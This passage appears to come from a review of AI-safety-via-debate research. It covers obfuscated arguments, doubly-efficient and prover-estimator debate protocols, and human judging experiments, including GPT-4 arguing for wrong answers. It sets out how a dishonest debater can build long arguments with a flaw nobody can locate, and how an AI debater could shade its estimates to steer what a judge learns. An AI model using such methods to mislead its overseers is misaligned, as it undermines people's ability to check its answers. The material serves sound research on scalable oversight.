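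The debates also needed a rule for assigning probabilities to claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater knows that one of them must be false but not which. Giving each 50% suggests a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each claim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims hold. The honest debater then gives A 50% and B 0%, because B must be false if A is true, and this correctly rules out the combination.

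### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Even with these rules, dishonest debaters had a strategy the team could not stop. They could build a long argument in which one or a few steps were wrong and neither debater knew which. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only answer that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments".

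Such an argument works under four conditions:

1. A small number of wrong steps is enough to make the whole argument invalid.
2. The argument is so long that checking steps at random will probably miss them.
3. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are.
4. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that an opponent should be expected to find the flaw if there is one.

The last condition matters because some true conclusions also need long arguments in which every step has to hold. A dishonest debater can respond to such an argument exactly as an honest debater responds to an obfuscated one, by saying that there must be an error somewhere but that they cannot tell where.

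Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048. If the honest debater picks one anyway, the dishonest debater splits that range in the same way and continues.

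The team doesn't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as the team could see, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published three such arguments as trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easier way to find the flaw in each than reading every node.

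A general method for building an obfuscated argument starts with the debater picking a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of these two statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many useful false assumptions.

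Formal logic allows an exact version. There, "B implies P" is false only when B is true and P is false. To defend a false claim P, the debater picks an unrelated statement B with an even chance of being true and asserts two things:

- B implies P.
- If B implies P, then P.

The first statement is false if B is true, and the second is false if B is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and finding out which means finding out whether B is true. Splitting every statement again in the same way gives four statements, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and each has about a one in a thousand chance of being the false one.

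A judge who has time to check 20 steps of a 1,000-step obfuscated argument with one flaw has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, the judge finds no error, just as with an honest argument. A judge who began at even odds and found no error should therefore raise the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to only 50.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 900 steps. An argument that fails only if at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong is much easier to test, since 20 checks would find an error about 88% of the time if 100 steps were wrong.

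The honest arguments had a related problem. When the team wrote out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, one had more than 20 nodes and the other around 30 before they were half finished. In the final steps, the debaters disagreed most when the honest one was almost certain that a step was right and the dishonest one gave it a 96% chance. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 29%. If "almost certain" means 99.99%, the expected score under the scoring rule favours the honest debater only if the judge is more than 99.3% sure of the step. Barnes and Christiano think it is probably unreasonable to expect that much confidence.

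Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could use their own quick ways of understanding a subject to find the important part of a huge argument and show it to the judge. But an expert's reasons for believing something may be structured very differently from an argument that a layperson can follow. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems, but that experience doesn't help find a wrong step in an argument built along other lines. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough power to verify. Both debaters might then just as well write out their whole proofs for a model of the human judge to check.

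One proposed remedy was to hold a second debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the expert's suspicion may rest on experience that is hard to put into an argument. The evidence also has gaps. It consists of arguments the researchers built themselves, with no count of how often judges fell for them, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, but the experiments showed that people arguing in ordinary language can create it often, and for questions unrelated to cryptography.

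### Whether obfuscation is a judge bias

The judge in the calculation above checks every step correctly and draws the right conclusion from what they find, but still cannot tell the two arguments apart. The honest side wins with probability σ(*q* + *b*), where *q* is its advantage in evidence and *b* is the judge's bias. Here *b* is zero, but *q* is only 0.02 after 20 clean checks. Choosing more careful judges or training them to resist their prejudices would not change this.

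The judge still has to decide, and any fixed policy produces errors. Trusting every long argument that survives 20 checks lets through 98% of the obfuscated ones, while distrusting all such arguments means that every honest one loses too. The judge's biases may then decide the outcome. A judge who is too reassured by a check that finds no flaw will tend to trust these arguments, and one who dislikes complicated arguments will tend to distrust them.

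More checking reduces this kind of error, but not a shared misconception. Fifty judges who each check a different 20 steps will cover all 1,000. But the work needed grows with the length of the argument. With a million steps, 20 checks find a single flaw in only one debate out of 50,000. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe obfuscation as a possible quantitative limitation of both debate and amplification.

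### Doubly-efficient debate

One response was to give up recursion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They treat human judgment as an oracle that answers any question in a single step. The task is to carry out a long set of instructions, some of which call for human judgment. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post explaining the work, gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes judgment.

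Alice writes out every step of the task, predicting the human's answer wherever the instructions ask for one. Bob points to a single step that he says is wrong. The judge checks that step, asking the human at most one question, and decides the debate on that step alone. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself requires, even if the dishonest debater uses far more. Obfuscation does not arise, because every step is small enough to check and Bob can go through them all.

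People do not always answer the same question the same way, so a second version has Alice predict the probability of each answer. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge samples many human answers and compares the result with Alice's prediction. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out this version in full. The number of samples does not depend on the length of the task, but it can still be large. In the simplest case, the paper's formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100, or about 20 million with natural logarithms. Constants in proofs of this type are often much larger than would be needed in practice.

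Repeated sampling deals with random error but not with systematic error, because the theory takes the human's answers as the standard of correctness.

Holland and colleagues also found that Alice can exploit the small deviations the judge has to tolerate in her figures. She might, for example, shade her estimates slightly up or down to convey something about a hypothesis that is not under discussion. The shading in each round is too small to lose her the debate, but the information can accumulate in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge may therefore reach the correct verdict while a debater shapes what else they learn, for instance through the choice and order of true claims. Their partial remedy is to check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

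The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that make its own reasoning far shorter. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. With recursion, Alice would write her own 1,000 steps, Bob would choose one, and she would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000.

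*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this saving brings the old problem back. Some of the 1,000 steps may be questions that neither debater can answer. Alice can respond to all of them as if she knew the answers and get exactly one wrong. Bob then has no way to know which step to choose.

The post proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. His secret knowledge of the factors, which the post calls a trapdoor, lets him expose her if she gets it wrong. If she cannot distinguish his question from the real ones, she cannot treat it differently.

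Some kinds of problem have no trapdoor. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into an output that is practically impossible to trace back. Suppose the problem is to find an input that produces a given output. Bob can set it by picking an input and computing its output, but if the output is fixed in advance, he would have to solve the problem himself first. A commenter also asked what would stop Alice from answering "I don't know" to Bob's test questions. The reply was that such answers count against her only if the test questions are known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to state that assumption usefully.

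### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, approached the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. In the earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose the wrong step. In theirs he only has to say how likely each step is to be right, and Alice has to show that his estimate is off. The debate runs as follows:

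1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on it from step 2 until they reach a question small enough for the human judge.

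The payment to Alice in each round, which Bob loses, is

weight × bet × (outcome − Bob's earlier probability)

Alice's bet is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the outcome is the human's answer. In earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides whether each sub-claim is true, and the outcome is 1 if the results make the claim true and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob gives a claim 30% and Alice bets "too low". If his probabilities for the sub-claims then imply that the claim is true 80% of the time, she earns 0.5 times the weight on average. She also receives an initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

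If Alice presents an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw in an unknown place, Bob knows that something is wrong, so he can give the conclusion a probability near zero while still giving each step 99.9%. If Alice bets that 99.9% is too low for some step, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. The opposite bet also averages zero. She could profit only by knowing where the flaw is, and then she would have to reveal it.

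An honest Alice can beat a Bob who lies. If Bob gives a low probability to a true claim, he must eventually become inconsistent or contradict the human judge. Since Alice knows the right answers, she can follow his errors to that point. The weights rise each round, so she wins more there than she may have lost in all the earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, in a sense explained below, she can guarantee herself a minimum average payment whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payment close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The results hold on average over many questions, not for each one, and assume that Bob adapts to Alice's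 strategy during training. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so long arguments need many rounds with few sub-claims each.

Alice's argument must be ρ-stable, which limits how much its conclusion can depend on any small part of it. If each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose the main claim is that a majority of studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If errors fall evenly on the favourable studies, each must have a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof where all of 1,000 steps must hold,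 a 0.1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the proof certain to fail, provided that exactly one step is wrong each time, so ρ is 1,000.

Without stability, Bob could lie about the main claim while shifting each of his probabilities for the sub-claims so little that Alice would gain almost nothing by pointing it out. The protocol therefore cannot establish true conclusions when Alice can find only fragile arguments for them, though it still protects against false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this natural where fuzzy human judgment is involved, because an argument that depends on many imprecise steps all being right deserves suspicion. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for the rest.

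An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project later, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not substantially change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty was always to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the protocol would also reject the honest physics arguments, which have many steps that all have to hold. She did not think the work solved the examples in the 2020 post. One reply was that most people who knew about the problem would still learn something from a proof that only the true arguments are at risk.

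That proof narrows the danger, because a judge who follows the protocol may fail to learn something true, which is safer than rewarding a lie. But it doesn't establish how many important questions have stable arguments, and Barnes's objection still applies to those that don't. She would rather see experiments with well-trained human judges and a high standard of accuracy. In the same exchange, others agreed that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

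### How many judgments a debate needs

Two papers from 2026 work out how much human judgment a debate requires in principle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. The paper models a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates.

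To settle any problem that depends on its whole input, the judge must query at least log₂(*n*) bits for an input of *n* bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this minimum at around 20 queries for a million-bit input. By their formula, a problem whose circuit has a trillion gates would take up to 43. Both numbers are tiny compared with the size of the computation. They also show that a number of queries proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem that efficient debate can settle, a class that slightly extends the PSPACE class of the 2018 paper.

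These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong gate. Obfuscated arguments are a problem because debaters with limited computing power can't find the error. Because there are so few queries, the verdict also depends on a single judged step. The theory assumes the judge reads that step correctly, but a human judge who misreads it will decide the whole debate wrongly.

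*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses debaters with limited computing power. Its protocol is simpler than prover–estimator debate but covers the same stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors, using the same number ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that give him the best chance of hitting an error, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

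Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and a majority would settle it. If most of the papers don't support the claim, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of catching an error. Checking 16 at random would catch one about 99% of the time. If she says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, she loses for making such a fragile argument.

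In general, if sensitivity is at most ρ in each of *d* rounds, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so the debaters may have to repeat the debate many times. Unlike the guarantee for prover–estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together; he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

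Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. If an argument has 1,000 separate steps that must all hold, and the judge answers 20 questions, the chance of accepting the argument when it is sound and the chance in some case where it is flawed differ by at most 2 percentage points, the same as with random checking. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the judge would need at least 800 questions.

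The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that has no information about the steps except the human's answers. A debater with a faster way to recognise a bad step could still do better, and Barnes hopes for a protocol that could use such knowledge. Li and colleagues mention the same possibility. Researchers in other areas of complexity theory have got past similar limits by examining how the oracle works inside, but with human judgment that would require being able to "read the code" behind it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

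## Human debaters and human judges on reading questions, 2022 to 2023

While theorists worked on the rules of debate, researchers at New York University (NYU) tested whether it helps people with questions they could not answer reliably alone. They used QuALITY, the dataset behind one of Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments. Most of its stories are science fiction of about 5,000 words. A careful reader can normally work out the answers to its questions, but someone in a hurry often gets them wrong. Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced the dataset in *QuALITY* (2021). Their annotators, who checked the questions with no time limit, rated 81.3% of the hard ones as needing at least a long paragraph or two of the story.

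### Two arguments and 90 seconds

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers as debaters. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A writer who had read the story argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters and picked one to three snippets from the text to support it. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

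The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' snippets, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues give exact accuracies for three groups of questions, which differ in how they chose the wrong answer:

| The wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
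|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets helped in every group. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points when the arguments were added, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The time limit does not seem to explain this. Judges who saw arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and in a pilot, limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference.

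In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

The judges also favoured longer arguments. Every ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the argument's answer, and every extra snippet added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so this preference favoured neither side overall. Either side can still exploit it, and training a model on such verdicts would reward it for using all the space available.

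The judge read arguments from both writers but no rebuttals, which makes the experiment closer to double consultancy than to debate. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need counter-arguments that point out specific flaws in the other side's case.

### One round of counter-arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They reused the earlier arguments and hired new writers to rebut them. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the more accurate half of 32 freelancers after a pilot. The judges could still read the story, and had five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. They made one judgment after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they also judged questions with the snippets but without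 the arguments.

This time judges could abstain. The bonuses at first made it worth answering when a judge was at least 60% sure. The judges turned out to be more confident than expected, so Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%. The final judgments were:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% threshold, with arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
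| 75% threshold, without arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% threshold, with arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Reading the counter-arguments had little effect on accuracy. At the lower threshold, it went from 72.8% to 72.2%. At the higher threshold, it rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but it rose nearly as much for judges who saw no arguments.

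Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, which averaged above 7 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers. About 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. Some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and for those a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer.

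### Debaters who had read the story and judges who had not

Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the questions but withheld the story from the judge. Between February and August 2023 they ran debates among 19 people: 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. Everyone both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

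The debates used only questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone had got right with unlimited time. The questions also had to require more than a sentence or two of context. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each side a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

A debate ran as follows:

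1. The judge read the question and the two answers and stated a probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's. A speech could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software checked quotations against the story and highlighted them in yellow.
3. The judge updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see, and could ask questions, demand evidence or explain what was still unclear.
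4. The judge either ended the debate or asked for another round, in which the debaters spoke in turn.

The judge saw neither speech until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have given them away.

Judges received an hourly wage whatever they decided, and competed on a leaderboard for the best average score. The score for a debate was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

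A judge who ended at 90% on the right answer scored −0.15 before the length penalty, and one who ended at 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.3. As with the scoring rule in the OpenAI debates, judges did best on average by reporting what they really believed. Another round was worth the length penalty if the judge expected it to turn a well-founded 90% into 92%. Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer, so moving the judge from 60% to 80% raised the debater's score, even though a verdict without probabilities would have been the same.

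For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the consultant defended the right answer half the time. Consultants had twice as much space for text and quotations as a debater, so a judge could see as much material in each round as in a debate. As in the debates, the judge decided when to stop.

### Accuracy and confidence

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, including some in which GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant:

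| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

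Judges were right 10 percentage points more often with human debaters than with human consultants, and they needed less time and less of the story. Debates revealed 3.5% of the text on average, and consultancies 5.8%. The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). One more correct verdict in a consultancy would have pushed the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold under the same test.

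The conditions also differed in ways other than the presence of an opponent. The researchers developed consultancy only in June, so its participants were a somewhat different group and had less practice at it. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between individual judges, the result was still significant, but only barely (p = 0.049).

Some questions had faulty answer keys, so no judge could be expected to reach 100% accuracy. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors, and a debater opened by admitting that neither answer was correct. Judges had to predict which answer the question writer had marked as right. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Accuracy varied widely between judges, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged.

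Calibration error measures the gap between a judge's stated confidence and how often they are right. The researchers grouped verdicts by confidence in bands of 10 percentage points and averaged the gaps, so an error of 0.11 means an average gap of 11 points. Debate judges were somewhat underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

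Overconfidence lowered judges' scores. A judge who gives both answers 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average debate judge scored −0.89, only slightly better, and judges in the other three conditions did worse. Before the penalty for length, debate judges averaged roughly −0.8, but they would have averaged −0.63 if they had said 84% every time with the same share of right verdicts. Stated confidence can carry more information than a bare verdict, but using it as a training reward would also pass on the judges' overconfidence.

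Bowman, who worked on all three studies, described the result as both reassuring and worrying. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reported that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions after months of practicing several hours a week and discussing what had gone wrong.

### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued in place of people. GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also gave it low marks for how well it responded to its opponent.

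GPT-4 was worse than human consultants at deceiving judges. Judges believed a human consultant who argued for the wrong answer 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Its false arguments were poor enough to give it away, but when it argued honestly, judges still suspected a lie they had missed.

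Michael and colleagues read these results as a trend in which replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human debaters raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. But each trend has only two points, and GPT-4 and the humans differed in more than skill. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at deception. They also did little to optimise its prompts. The next round of experiments, in 2024, selected model debaters for persuasiveness.

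### Where the judges went wrong

After the experiment, the researchers reviewed every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Based on the reported percentages, there were about 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies. A verdict could have several causes. The first two columns below show shares of the wrong verdicts. The last two, calculated from those shares, show the approximate number of cases per 100 sessions, which is a fairer comparison because consultancies ended in wrong verdicts more often.

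| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies | Per 100 debates | Per 100 consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% | 7 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% | 6 | 5 |
| Judge followed a false intuition that the dishonest side encouraged | 29% | 24% | 5 | 6 |
| Judge decided after a single round | 25% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
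| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | 1 | 2 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 14 |

The last row accounts for most of debate's advantage. In about 14% of consultancies, or more than one in four of those with a dishonest consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer because they never saw the decisive passage. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and wants the judge to see that passage.

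One question, which the researchers picked as an illustration, asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to a group of Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance near the United States, and the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and the judge ended at 99% for the right answer.

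In a consultancy on the same question, a dishonest consultant used the same line about the United States. The judge pressed for more evidence over 11 rounds and asked what a defender of the other answer would quote. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested but left out the invoice in the car. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

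Having an opponent did much less to reduce the judge's own mistakes. Judges missed clear arguments and followed false intuitions about as often in debates as in consultancies, though the numbers were small. These errors affect the verdict even when an opponent is there to point them out. In the earlier model's terms, the opponent mostly raised *q*, the evidence available to the judge, and did little to reduce *b*, the judge's bias.

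Six of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong ended after one round. In one, the question was whether a man who had killed someone still felt emotion or had given in to cold logic. The honest debater quoted a tear running down his cheek. The judge thought this argument relied too much on the start of the story and expected no useful follow-up, so they gave 70% to cold logic and stopped. Stopping after one round leaves the judge with two unanswered arguments, as in the single-turn study. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another after any change of mind, or paying more for correct verdicts, but they did not test these changes.

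Debate also depends on the honest debater's skill. In about 11 of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. This mistake may be no more common than in consultancy, where only about half the sessions had an honest speaker. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make it less often. But better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers, and the researchers could not tell how many correct verdicts resulted from the dishonest debater's mistakes.

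The researchers assigned the labels using their own judgment, and labeled only wrong verdicts. Estimating how much stopping early increases the risk of a wrong verdict would require knowing how often judges stopped after one round and were right. Bowman was more concerned about mistakes that persist after training, such as a fallacy that people keep falling for however often someone corrects them. He thought there was little good evidence on how common such mistakes are.

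### Why the results of 2022 and 2023 differ

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why debate seemed to work in their experiment but not in those of Parrish and colleagues. They did not test any of the explanations separately.

One difference between the studies is length. In the two-turn study, nobody had to defend an argument after its rebuttal, and the people who wrote the opening arguments weren't writing for a debate. In the 2023 study, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied risked having to defend the lie. The 2023 debates weren't much longer, averaging 2.7 rounds, so if length mattered, it was probably because debaters knew the judge could ask for another round.

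Another possible explanation is that judges could ask questions. In early pilots where they couldn't, debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters repeated the same arguments, nobody cleared up judges' basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. These observations support the explanation, but they come from informal trials, not a comparison of accuracy.

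The last difference is the information gap between debaters and judges. Judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, and with no other help they got between 62.5% and 70.2% of the single-turn questions right, so they didn't have to rely on the arguments. Judges in 2023 had only what the debaters gave them. Michael and colleagues describe both earlier studies as giving judges 90 seconds, but the two-turn study allowed five minutes, which left its judges even less dependent on the debaters.

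*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a later experiment that bears on the second and third explanations. The debates lasted two rounds, and the AI judge could not see the story or ask questions. Debate still outperformed ordinary consultancy, so in that setting it did not need a judge who could intervene. Double consultancy closed most of the gap, which suggests that hearing both sides helped more than hearing them answer each other. However, an AI judge may not need the clarifications that people asked for, so these results may not hold for human judges.

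The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and a set of relevant snippets, while Michael and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent helps someone who would otherwise hear from a single adviser. Both results could be true of the same judges. If a 2022 judge had seen only a dishonest writer's argument and not the story, the other writer's argument might have helped a great deal.

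The 2023 study did not test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. The quotations accounted for all of the improvement in 2022 and may account for much of it in 2023. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, so the amount quoted cannot by itself explain the 2023 result. But consultants chose quotations to support one answer, while debaters supplied passages for both.

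### What a verified quotation does for the judge

Once the software confirms that a passage is in the story, the judge can focus on what it means and what the debater has left out. According to Bowman, the demand for evidence is why debaters trained to win would not simply make things up. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael likewise says that the quotations provide "some ground truth".

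An accurate quotation can still mislead, as with Pashkov's statement that he favoured any disturbance near the United States. Quotations also can't prove that a story lacks a passage, and participants learned to exploit this. When a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant could claim that the story contained none. A debate opponent can refute that claim by quoting the evidence.

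With no opposing debater, judges in consultancies had to find gaps in the quoted evidence themselves. The interface showed where each quotation came from in the story, so they could ask for the text in between. In one consultancy, the question was why people in a story had their bodies altered to live on other planets. The dishonest consultant said the main benefit was superhuman powers and quoted half a sentence about the advantages of altered bodies. Over many rounds, the judge asked for the words before and after it. According to the next lines, few people would do the work for pay, so a law allowed convicts to shorten their sentences by doing it. The judge eventually chose the right answer, but Michael and colleagues say such success was unusual.

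The judges in Michael and colleagues' study learned to ask for evidence against the other answer, to request particular passages, and not to trust a consultant just for being cooperative. Consultants learned to appear cooperative. In debates, judges could ask for less evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. But this works only if the opponent notices the false claim and the judge gives them time to reply.

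Verified quotations may also help explain why Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. A dispute about a short story usually depends on a few passages that a judge can read. The researchers note that their experiment also used different questions and rules from the physics debates, and that harder questions might bring the problem back.

In most RLHF preference comparisons, a rater choosing between two chatbot replies usually has no source that settles which is better and no software to confirm that the facts in either are real. Some replies include citations, but the rater has to check them, and a reply without citations may still be right. Many comparisons also concern tone, advice or the quality of an explanation, which no passage can settle. Even with a text available, a rater in a hurry may accept invented facts, as one of Wen and colleagues'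 evaluators did.

Bowman proposes equivalents of story quotations for other subjects, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. These would leave the judge with more to do than a quotation does. A link shows that a paper exists, but the judge still has to decide whether its methods are sound and whether other papers contradict it. Running code shows only what it does on the inputs tried.

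## Debaters selected for persuasiveness, 2024

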